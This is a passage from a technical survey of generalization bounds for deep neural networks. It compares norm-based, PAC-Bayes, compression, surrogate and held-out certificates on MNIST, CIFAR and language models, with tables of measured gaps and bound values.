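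| $h$ | Measured gap | Spectral quantity | VC figure | $d_{\rm R}$ | $\sqrt{d_{\rm R}/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0205 | $3.1\times10^{15}$ | $9.3\times10^{8}$ | $6.4\times10^{7}$ | 32.7 |
| 128 | 0.0187 | $2.7\times10^{15}$ | $9.6\times10^{8}$ | $6.1\times10^{7}$ | 31.9 |
| 256 | 0.0191 | $2.1\times10^{15}$ | $1.1\times10^{9}$ | $5.6\times10^{7}$ | 30.5 |
| 512 | 0.0186 | $2.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.3\times10^{9}$ | $5.3\times10^{7}$ | 29.8 |
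| 1,024 | 0.0215 | $4.8\times10^{15}$ | $2.3\times10^{9}$ | $5.3\times10^{7}$ | 29.6 |
| 2,048 | 0.0160 | $1.0\times10^{16}$ | $6.1\times10^{9}$ | $5.0\times10^{7}$ | 28.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.0210 | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | $2.1\times10^{10}$ | $4.8\times10^{7}$ | 28.3 |

For the widest network, the Riemannian Dimension gives 28, more than a thousand times the gap. In nats, it is about 38,000 times too large. The same conversion gives about 600 for the VC figure. The spectral quantity does not go under a square root, and dividing it by $\sqrt n$ still leaves $6\times10^{13}$.

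The Riemannian Dimension falls steadily as the network widens, while the number of weights grows 19-fold. The generalization gap has no clear trend. It varies between 0.016 and 0.0215, and with 10,000 test images and an error near 2%, each measurement has a sampling error of about 0.0014. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two orderings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The Riemannian Dimension orders 11 of the 21 pairs of networks the same way as the gap, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.05. The spectral quantity matches the gap on 13 pairs, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.24. With seven networks, neither value differs noticeably from chance.

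Li and Xu attribute the fall in the Riemannian Dimension to feature compression. The later layers do compress, and at width 4,096 the features entering the last seven layers have effective ranks between 12 and 59. But these layers contribute little to the total count of important directions, which weights each layer's effective rank by the sum of its input and output widths. This count rises by 20%, from 14.7 million at $h=64$ to 17.7 million at $h=4{,}096$, and the first three weight matrices account for over 90% of it at both widths. The Riemannian Dimension still falls because the average logarithm per direction drops from about 4.4 nats to 2.7.

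These logarithms depend on the precision $\varepsilon$, which Li and Xu chose separately for each network by searching for the value that minimizes the one-shot bound, with 500 search steps for each MNIST network. The tables do not list the chosen values, so some of the decline may reflect a coarser $\varepsilon$ for the wider networks instead of simpler features. The figure of 28 also leaves out the bound's term proportional to $\varepsilon$ and its unspecified constant.

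For the narrow networks, simply counting weights gives a smaller complexity term than the Riemannian Dimension. The network with $h=64$ has 6.0 million weights, so storing it at 8 bits per weight takes 33 million nats, about half its Riemannian Dimension. At $h=4{,}096$, the same count gives 637 million nats, 13 times the Riemannian Dimension.

### Deeper networks on CIFAR-10

The trend is much clearer for residual networks, which Li and Xu trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The number in each network's name is its depth.

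| Network | Measured gap | VC figure | $d_{\rm R}$ | $\sqrt{d_{\rm R}/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.0752 | $6.7\times10^{7}$ | $8.8\times10^{6}$ | 13.3 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.0695 | $1.9\times10^{8}$ | $1.0\times10^{7}$ | 14.1 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.0627 | $3.9\times10^{8}$ | $6.3\times10^{6}$ | 11.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0637 | $6.5\times10^{8}$ | $5.2\times10^{6}$ | 10.2 |
| ResNet-74 | 0.0615 | $1.2\times10^{9}$ | $3.2\times10^{6}$ | 8.0 |
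| ResNet-110 | 0.0576 | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | $2.6\times10^{6}$ | 7.2 |

The Riemannian Dimension ranks 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the measured generalization gap, while the VC figure reverses the order of 14. For ResNet-110, the bound is 7.2, about 125 times the gap.

However, the theorem covers only fully connected networks. Li and Xu computed the dimension as if the residual networks were fully connected, so the product of spectral norms they use for how much the later layers amplify a change ignores the direct path around each block. If 100 layers each had spectral norm 0.9, the product would be about 0.00003, but the direct path would pass the change on at full size.

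In the three deepest networks, the measured effective rank at the input layer is zero. If the amplification estimate were valid, we could set the first layer's weights to zero without changing the scores by more than $\varepsilon$. But a network with a first layer of zeros gives every image the same scores, so either $\varepsilon$ is too large to separate a working classifier from a useless one, or the estimate of the amplification is too low.

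The effective ranks reported for the shallow networks may be too low. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed each layer's features with a random projection to at most an eighth of their dimension. In ResNet-20, the effective rank at each of the five layers they list is exactly an eighth of the dimension, such as 2,048 out of 16,384, so the projection has capped these values. The true decline with depth may therefore be steeper than the table shows, but the absolute values are not reliable bounds.

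### True labels, random labels and normalized margins

A useful bound should also distinguish a network that learned from one that memorized. To test this, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and no regularization. During training, the product of the spectral norms followed the generalization gap closely at first. It kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

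At the end of training, the networks trained on true and random labels had similar distributions of margins. Bartlett and colleagues then divided each margin by the complexity term of their bound, leaving out its logarithms. This separated the two distributions, and the network trained on true labels had the larger normalized margins. Normalized margins were much larger on MNIST, the easier dataset, than on CIFAR-10, but with random labels they were slightly smaller on MNIST. Weight decay did not visibly change the distributions.

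So the bound tracks the difficulty of the task, at least for this architecture. It works less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, because the normalized margins there looked like those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. But a network trained on the true labels of CIFAR-100 can beat chance on new images, and one trained on random labels cannot, so normalized margins do not capture the whole difference. The comparison also concerns only relative sizes, and the bound itself is vacuous.

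### Bounds that grow with the training set

More data should lower a generalization bound. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, trained on MNIST subsets of different sizes $n$ with a batch size of 1 and the stopping rule described above. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$.

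The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues both contain these quantities, and both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ despite their factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Ten times as much data lowers the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. Setting $\gamma$ to the median margin reduces the growth only to $n^{0.48}$ and makes the margin loss 0.5.

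The result depends on the training method. With a batch size of 32, the bounds shrank as $n^{-0.23}$, more slowly than the test error, which fell as $n^{-0.44}$. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant. Nagarajan and Kolter also varied the batch size at a fixed $n$ of 16,384. Smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but bounds about a hundred times larger.

Measuring the distance from a better reference point would not help much. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on independent training sets, and the distance between the trained networks also grew with $n$. All networks on the straight line between each pair had the same test error, so training ends in a region of good networks that gets wider as $n$ grows. A wider region should make generalization easier, but it makes these bounds larger.

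Nagarajan also considered a simpler explanation in his thesis, that bumps in the scores around the training examples might make the training margins unrepresentative. He found no strong evidence for it. By contrast, counting weights gives a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, because the number of weights $p$ does not change with $n$. The norm-based bounds remove the explicit dependence on $p$, but the norms themselves depend on $n$.

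### A learner for which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that choosing different norms would not solve the problem, and they prove this for a linear classifier. Each input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $x_1=2yv$ for a fixed vector $v$ of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part is pure noise, with $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/D$.

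The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase $y$ times its score on every training example. The resulting weights are

$$w_1=2nv,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

We can work out what it does when $D=1{,}000\,n$.

- **On new inputs**, the first part contributes $4y$ to the score. The noise part has standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}\approx1$, so it flips the sign with probability about 0.00004.
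- **On training examples**, the noise vector $x_{2,i}$ is itself one of the terms of $w_2$. It adds about $32y$, and the total is about $36y$.
- **On training examples with the noise reversed**, that is, with $-x_2$ in place of $x_2$ and the same label, the score is about $4y-32y=-28y$. The classifier gets every one of them wrong.

Uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound here because the reversed training set $S'$ has the same distribution as the original set $S$, since Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may discard a fraction $\delta$ of all possible training sets. For each remaining set, it must limit the difference between test error and error on that set, for every classifier that training produces from any of the remaining sets. If $\delta\le1/4$, at least one pair $S$ and $S'$ remains for which the classifier trained on $S$ has a test error of at most a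 small $\epsilon$ but an error of 1 on $S'$. The bound is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$.

The result holds even if the class contains only classifiers that this learner actually produces, all with tiny test errors. It also covers bounds that give each classifier its own value. A standard norm bound illustrates the problem. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margin is about 36, so

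$$\frac{B\,\|w\|}{\gamma\sqrt n}\approx\frac{5.7\times6}{36}\approx0.94$$

at every $n$.

The theorem assumes that the dimension $D$ grows a little faster than $n$, so the problem changes with the size of the training set. It also assumes training without regularization, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work with weight decay. Most importantly, the theorem concerns two-sided bounds. The classifier does much worse on the reversed set than on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting, so a bound only on how much test error exceeds training error would not have to cover this case. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both directions, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds are subject to the same lower limit.

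Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in an ordinary neural network, though by experiment, not proof. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input's class is the sphere it lies on. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units learned this task, and its test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that SGD generally finds networks that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training data.

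### Bounding a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but change how uniform convergence enters the argument. They apply it to a surrogate $Q$, a predictor (possibly randomized) that behaves like the learned network $w$ but depends less on the training data. The expected gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[R(w)-\hat R(w)\big]=\mathbb E\big[R(w)-R(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(w)\big].$$

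Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. The last part is the extra training error of the surrogate.

Their main example simplifies the one above. Inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and the label says whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are not in the training set but become training inputs when every bit is flipped. Its training error is 0 and its test error is at most $n/2^{2d}$. But flipping every bit of every training input and labeling the results correctly gives an equally likely training set on which the same classifier is almost always wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

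To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues randomly redraw the first $k$ bits of each training input and average the resulting classifiers. The test error stays the same on average, and the training error rises by less than $n/2^{2d}$. The average error on the flipped set falls from nearly 1 for the original classifier to about $2^{-k}$ for the surrogate, because a redraw rarely reproduces the original bits. For 100-bit strings and $n=60{,}000$, their bound on the expected gap is below 0.001 with $k=30$ and about 0.85 with $k=20$.

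They treat linear regression with more features than examples in a similar way. The predictor that fits all the noisy labels exactly belongs to no class with a small uniform bound, but the predictor fitted to the same inputs with noise-free labels does belong to such a class, under conditions on the input distribution.

Constructing either surrogate requires knowing how the learner goes wrong. In the first example its errors are at the flipped inputs, and in the second we know which part of each label is noise. Nobody knows this for a trained deep network. A surrogate that ignores the data makes the identity uninformative, because the last part is then the entire gap, and using the network itself as the surrogate changes nothing. The reply therefore shows that the theorem does not rule out uniform convergence as a tool, but the reply does not provide a bound for deep networks.

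### Limits on every bound of a given kind

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) examine when a bound can be close to the true test error for all data distributions and learning algorithms, regardless of how the bound is proved. They first consider bounds that use only the training set, the learned predictor and the class of predictors.

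Suppose the class can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the training set contains $n\le d/2$ random draws from these inputs. A predictor that fits the training set could have arisen in two ways.

1. The true labels come from this predictor, and the algorithm outputs it whenever it fits the data. The test error is 0.
2. The true labels are random, and the algorithm picked this predictor at random from all those that fit. It is wrong on about half of the inputs outside the training set, so its test error is at least about $(d-n)/(2d)$.

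A bound that depends only on the training set and the predictor has the same value in both cases. It must therefore be wrong by at least $(d-n)/(4d)$ in one of them, which is $1/8$ at $n=d/2$ and close to $1/4$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

A bound that also takes the learning algorithm into account can do better, but if the algorithm learns some tasks well from few examples, there are other tasks on which no bound can detect its failure. The clearest example uses linear functions modulo 11. Two different such functions agree on only one input in 11, so the test error is either 0 or about 0.91. The algorithm prefers functions from a particular subspace. When one of these fits the training set, the data are often not enough to determine whether the true function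 is in the subspace. Any estimate of the test error is then off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, so no estimate does much better than a coin flip between 0 and 0.91.

Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a bound for networks with many more weights than examples should state the distributions for which it is meant to be tight, or assume something about the algorithm. They say their first theorem covers norm-based, PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds, but acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorems do not imply that a bound must be loose for a particular network trained on real images. One could also reply that a bound need not be tight in every case, since we can check whether it is tight for each trained network.

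### Correlation across thousands of networks

Several large studies tested only whether the bounds rank networks correctly, regardless of how large the bounds are. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. According to the summary in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), PAC-Bayes measures and some measures of sharpness (how much the training loss rises when the weights change a little) correlated well with generalization, while many norm-based measures were less reliable. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) adds that spectral measures such as the product of spectral norms had only limited correlation with the gap.

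Even the measures that correlated well did so only moderately. Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by varying one training setting at a time, computing Kendall's $\tau$ and averaging the results. According to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), combinations of sharpness with a norm scored 0.360 when sharpness meant the average effect of random noise, and 0.398 when it meant the effect of the worst small change. A score of 0.398 means that about 70% of pairs of networks are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

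Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues followed up the same year with *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, which argues that averages over many networks can hide the settings in which a measure fails, and that researchers should judge a measure by how it holds up across settings. In Li and Xu's MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, for instance, the Riemannian Dimension has a $\tau$ of 0.05 on one set of networks and 0.73 on the other.

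The formula that combines two measures can also affect the score. Jiang and colleagues merged sharpness and norm into one number with prescribed formulas. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* keeps them as a pair and tests many definitions of each on datasets with their original labels. Neyshabur and others had earlier found that adding a norm to sharpness helped explain the difference between networks trained on true and on random labels, but explaining that difference is easier than ranking networks that all learned the same task.

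### Where the slack comes from

In the PAC-Bayes calculation for the example network, we can estimate how much each step contributes.

Replacing the norm form of the divergence with its logarithmic form lowered the bound from 17,000 to 93, by far the largest reduction from any single change. It also explains much of the difference between the spectral quantity and the Riemannian Dimension in the MNIST table.

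A more careful derandomization (the step from the noisy network to the trained one), using McAllester's constants, lowered the figure from 93 to 17. The step then loosens the bound little more than the margin does.

The proof assumes that the noise in a layer lines up with the layer's input, and that the later layers then amplify the result as much as they can. It allows the noise to stretch the input by up to $141\sigma$. For a fixed input of length 1, the noise vector has a length of only about $32\sigma$, and a next layer with stable rank 10 scales the length of a random vector by about a tenth of the layer's spectral norm. The typical effect is about 44 times smaller than the proof allows. Using this difference fully would reduce the bound by about 3.8 nats per weight, from 17 to about 11. Proving that the effect is this small for new inputs is difficult, as the factor for small preactivations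 in Nagarajan and Kolter's bound illustrates.

Even if the network amplified noise so little that it tolerated noise as large as its own weights, each weight would contribute $\frac12\ln2\approx0.35$ nats to the KL term, and the bound would still be 3.8. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would require noise on every weight about 46 times as large as a typical weight, which no improvement in the norm-product estimate of amplification can plausibly achieve. The remaining slack comes from a prior that spreads its mass equally over all 5 million directions. Reducing it takes a better prior or a compressed description of the network, which is how people obtain numerically optimized bounds.

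**Constants.** These matter most in the covering proof, where constants and logarithms raise the bound from 46 to 275,000, partly because of chaining.

A sharper calculation cannot remove the looseness that comes from covering the worst case over the whole class. A bound that depends only on the architecture must also hold for random labels. A bound that also uses the training set and the learned weights is still subject to the limits that Gastpar and colleagues prove, unless it is allowed to be loose on some tasks. A prior is one way to choose those tasks.

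## Obtaining a bound below one

If the prior spreads its mass evenly over all 5 million weights of the example network, the bound stays above 1 at any realistic noise level. Bounds below 1 come from changing the posterior, the prior or the network that the guarantee covers, usually by numerical search rather than a formula. The natural comparison for these bounds is a test on examples not used in training.

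### The guarantee from a held-out test set

Suppose we keep back 10,000 labelled examples. The network is fixed before anyone looks at them, so we need neither a union bound nor a divergence. With $\delta=0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error at most $\sqrt{\ln100/20{,}000}\approx0.015$ above the measured one. The binary form is tighter when the network makes few mistakes:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_{\rm test}\,\big\|\,R\big)\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{10{,}000}\approx0.00046 .$$

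If the network gets 2% of the test examples wrong, its true error is at most 2.5%. The limit is 5.7% for a measured error of 5%, and 0.05% for no mistakes. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks on the same test set raises the 2.5% limit only to 2.7%, because the union bound adds 6.9 nats to the 4.6 already in the bound.

A PAC-Bayes bound on 60,000 training examples would match the 2.5% only if the randomized network made no training mistakes and the divergence was at most about 1,480 nats, or 0.0003 nats per weight for the example network.

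The held-out guarantee depends only on the predictor's mistakes, so it would be just as good for a lookup table with the same mistakes. It can be used to certify that a network is accurate, but it doesn't explain why.

### Optimizing the posterior numerically

In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about 1%, and used that distance to scale the noise added to the weight. Dziugaite and Roy point out that this method fails for large networks, where changing a single weight often has a negligible effect, so testing weights one at a time does not show which are more sensitive. They instead choose the noise by gradient descent.

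1. **Train the network** with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images, with only two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9).
2. **Fix the prior** as Gaussian noise around the random initial weights, with a variance from a list chosen in advance.
3. **Optimize the posterior**, a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for every weight. It starts at the trained weights, and the search minimizes a smooth version of the training error plus the square-root term of McAllester's bound.
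4. **Evaluate the bound** in its binary form. The training error of the randomized network is itself an average over weights, so Dziugaite and Roy estimate it from 150,000 random draws and allow for the sampling error.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Divergence (nats) | Bound | Test error, randomized | Test error, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
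| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The complexity term for the first network is 0.011 nats per weight, compared with 6.0 in the counting bound. The binary form also tightens the bound to 16.1%, where McAllester's form would give about 24.5%. The divergence is 39 times larger for random labels than for true ones, so the bound also distinguishes between them.

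Dziugaite and Roy suggest that the true bounds might be substantially smaller, because larger networks have more symmetries. Accounting for the interchangeable order of 600 hidden units could save up to 3,242 nats, more than half of the KL divergence of 5,144. We can't subtract this saving here, because it requires a prior that treats all orderings alike, and a prior centred on particular initial weights favours some orderings over others.

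The guarantee covers the randomized network, whose test error is about twice that of the trained network. But the trained weights stay close to the centre of the optimized posterior, so the small divergence implies that they lie in a large region of weight space where the average error is low. It is still not known why SGD ends up in such a region.

For some shallow networks the randomness can be removed exactly. Biggs and Guedj (2022) treat networks with one hidden layer, inputs of length 1, and smooth activation functions such as the Gaussian error function. If a hidden unit outputs only the sign of its input and Gaussian noise is added to its weights, its average output is the error function of the noiseless input, up to scale. An ordinary network with error-function units therefore equals an average of noisy sign networks, and the proof avoids the spectral norm of a noise matrix, which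 produced the factor $\sqrt h$ in the norm bound. Their bound applies to the ordinary network and was below 1 for networks trained with plain SGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior at random initial weights is far from the trained network. But the prior has to be independent only of the examples on which we evaluate the bound. We can therefore train a prior $P_1$ on the first $n_0$ examples and measure the error $\hat R_2(Q)$ on the other $n_2=n-n_0$. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the result as

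$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_2(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)+\ln(2\sqrt{n_2}/\delta)}{n_2}.$$

The posterior may still use all $n$ examples. Suppose $n$ is 60,000 and the randomized network makes no training mistakes. With a random prior and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound is 8.0%. If training the prior on half of the examples reduces the divergence to 100 nats, the bound falls to 0.37%, even though the denominator is then only 30,000.

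The experiments in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) use such a split, with half the data for the prior unless stated otherwise. The prior overfits easily, so its training uses dropout, which switches off random units. The objective for the posterior comes from a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|r)\ge(r-q)^2/2r$ for $q<r$, which is tighter than the usual one when $r<1/4$. If $c$ is the right-hand side of the binary bound, solving for $r$ gives

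$$r\le\Big(\sqrt{q+c/2}+\sqrt{c/2}\Big)^2 .$$

At $q=0$ and $c=0.02$ this is 4%, about twice the exact value. The bound can also be used to choose the training settings, and even a search over 42 million combinations would add less than 0.0006 to $c$.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists, in a table of earlier results, a bound of about 2.3% from these experiments for a fully connected MNIST network with a test error of about 1.4%. Dziugaite and Roy's bound was 18.6% for a network of similar size on an easier two-class task.

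The objection is that such a guarantee is mostly a held-out test. If $Q=P_1$, the divergence is zero and the formula becomes a held-out bound on $n_2$ examples with a slightly larger logarithm. Some experiments come close to this. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) pretrained a convolutional network on 20% of MNIST's training set and a ResNet-18 on 60% or 70% of CIFAR-10's. Nearly all the learning took place during pretraining, which does not add to the divergence. The divergences were 4.7 and 1.6 nats, less than the roughly 10 nats that the formula adds for its confidence level.

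*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) replies that held-out examples play no part in training, whereas the examples not used for the prior help to determine the posterior, and the divergence measures how much they change it. In its experiments, SGD runs on a fraction of the data to predict the weights that SGD finds on all of it, and the prior is centered on that prediction. A small divergence then shows that the training method is stable on this kind of data, which a theory could try to derive, while a held-out test shows only the result. But the reply covers only the later part of training, because the first $n_0$ examples already produce an accurate network and the bound does not explain that accuracy.

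Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, compared data splits on six datasets and found that the best amount of data to use for the prior may depend on the dataset.

*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) avoids splitting the training set. It proves a bound for priors that depend on the whole set through a differentially private rule, which is a randomized rule under which changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor $e^\eta$. The prior then behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution. The best $\eta$ is often much less than 1, and such a small value is hard to achieve.

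### A prior over datasets

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, October 2026) proposes a bound intended to avoid both splitting the data and depending on the number of weights. It puts the prior on data distributions, using a Dirichlet process, a standard way to draw a probability distribution at random. The observed examples turn this prior into a posterior, another Dirichlet process that concentrates on them. Since a training algorithm maps each data distribution to a weight vector, the two processes induce a prior and a posterior over weights.

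The first step of the argument is sound. Processing can't increase a divergence, so the divergence between the weight distributions is at most that between the Dirichlet processes, which does not depend on depth or width. But the main theorem then divides the examples into cells and compares only how much probability the two processes give to each cell. This grouping can only lower the divergence, so the result is no longer an upper bound on the divergence between the weight distributions.

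With a single cell, the cell divergence is zero, and the theorem would wrongly limit the generalization gap to about 1% for every training algorithm, including one that memorizes random labels. The divergence between the full processes is infinite for Vashishtha's continuous base distribution, because the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples and the prior gives them none.

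Vashishtha reports numbers between 8.8% and 16.1% for six trained MNIST networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights, but these are not valid bounds. Each equals the network's training error plus 8.70 percentage points, regardless of what the network learned.

### Compressing, then counting bits

Instead of randomizing the network, we can compress it. Fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If the code describes a compressed network $\hat w$ in $\ell(\hat w)$ bits, the numbers $2^{-\ell}$ add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as the prior in a union bound with unequal shares:

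$$R(\hat w)\le\hat R(\hat w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ell(\hat w)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If the code is not prefix-free, we also have to spread the prior over the possible codeword lengths $\ell$, which adds about $2\ln\ell$ nats.

This is a covering argument with a non-uniform prior. The networks that the code can describe are the centres of the cover. If every description has $b$ bits, the formula is the finite-class bound with $\ln M=b\ln2$. A better code gives short descriptions to the networks that training is likely to produce, such as those with many zero weights. The pointwise dimension of the trained network at scale $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln2$ times the length of the shortest description of any network within $\varepsilon$ of it.

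Arora and colleagues (2018) showed that networks whose layers tolerate noise can be compressed to $q$ numbers with $r$ possible values each, which take $q\ln r$ nats to describe. Zhou and colleagues (2019) pruned and quantized trained networks and measured their compressed size. Their bound on the test error was about 46% for LeNet-5 on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, McAllester's form of the bound is below 1 only for a network compressed to less than about 460 kilobytes, even if the network makes no training errors.

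Lotfi and colleagues (2022) made the description much shorter by restricting training to a random subspace. The weights are $w_0+Av$, where $A$ is a fixed random matrix with few columns, so only the short vector $v$ has to be encoded. Göring and colleagues list the resulting bounds as 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100. For a bound of 11.6% with 60,000 examples, the description can be at most 1.3 kilobytes long.

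Code length also separates learning from memorizing. If a network fits every training label, the labels can be recovered from the network and the training images, so the network's description must encode them. For random labels in ten classes, this takes about $n\ln10$ nats. With no training mistakes, the binary bound is then $1-e^{-\ln10}=0.90$, which equals the error of guessing. A short description therefore does explain good test error, but the guarantee covers only the compressed network and does not explain why training finds compressible solutions.

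Language models raise two further problems. The first is that the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues (2024) mix the model's probabilities with a small uniform share. With a share of 0.001 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss is at most about 17.7 nats, and this range multiplies the complexity term. They combine the random subspace with low-rank weight updates, in a method called SubLoRA, and obtain nonvacuous bounds for compressed language models. The second problem is sample size, since the tokens of a document are not independent and the simplest argument counts each document as one example. A later paper by the same group derives bounds that treat individual tokens as the data points.

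### Using a surrogate to cover the original network

A compressed network and the original may agree on the training set and still differ on new inputs. To transfer the guarantee, Bazinet and colleagues measure how often they differ. The original network $w$ can err on an input only if the surrogate $\hat w$ errs or the two predictions differ, so

$$R(w)\le R(\hat w)+\Pr\big[w\text{ and }\hat w\text{ predict different classes}\big].$$

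Estimating the last probability requires new inputs but no labels. The bound on $R(\hat w)$ can come from any method that works for the surrogate, and the original network's architecture and training don't need to change.

Bazinet and colleagues tested several surrogates for a convolutional network on MNIST (0.50% test error) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (5.84% test error).

| Surrogate | Bound, MNIST | Bound, CIFAR-10 |
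|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network (SubLoRA) | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomized network (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on selected examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |

A norm-based bound on the same networks gave about three million on MNIST and $4\times10^{19}$ on CIFAR-10.

Pick-To-Learn uses another way of describing a network in few bits. If a network depends only on $k$ of the $n$ examples, the others can serve as its test set, and a union bound over the possible choices of $k$ examples adds $\ln\binom nk$ nats. Choosing 500 examples out of 43,200 adds about 2,700 nats. A random choice made in advance adds none, so the first row is an ordinary held-out test of a second network, plus its disagreement with the original. The size of the original network does not enter the calculation.

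The compressed surrogate also depends heavily on pretraining. For CIFAR-10 its adapter was only 0.03 kilobytes, and Bazinet and colleagues found that the surrogate improved marginally, if at all, after pretraining. The surrogate's bound was 20.2%, and its disagreement with the original network added 15 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10 the disagreement set had 9,000 images. If those images were labelled, testing the ResNet-18 on them directly would give a bound of 6.6%. The method is useful when labels are expensive, or when we want to compare two networks that are too large for any nonvacuous bound. For example, Bazinet and colleagues certified that 4-bit versions of the language models GPT-2 and DistilBERT have error rates within about 2 percentage points of the originals on a review-classification task.

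### Certifying through the learned features

Göring and colleagues bound the original network through its last hidden layer. They divide the training set into five folds and train five more networks, each without one fold. On the fold that a network has not seen, they apply a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the training examples whose features are closest. The bound adds three measured rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

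- the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the left-out fold;
- how often this classifier disagrees with the network trained without the fold;
- how often that network disagrees with the original one, measured on new unlabelled inputs.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The bound was 12.4%, against a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error 19.4%. The method requires training five extra networks, and it can fail. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the bound was 99.3%.

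The nearest-neighbour step cannot make the certificate tighter. The left-out fold has labels, so we could test the network trained without that fold directly on it, and the error there is at most the sum of the first two rates. The step helps diagnose where the error arises. When Göring and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour term fell steadily, and the double descent peak appeared only in the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network.

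Göring and colleagues also tested whether the features cause good generalization. A penalty that pushed the features of same-class examples apart left training accuracy near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards chance. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the network. They leave open how SGD learns well-separated features, so with this certificate, explaining generalization requires explaining the features rather than the weights.

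With features from a network pretrained on other data, only the first term remains. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, had a bound of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. Both bounds come from testing the classifier on about 10,000 held-out examples.

### The bounds and the test set side by side

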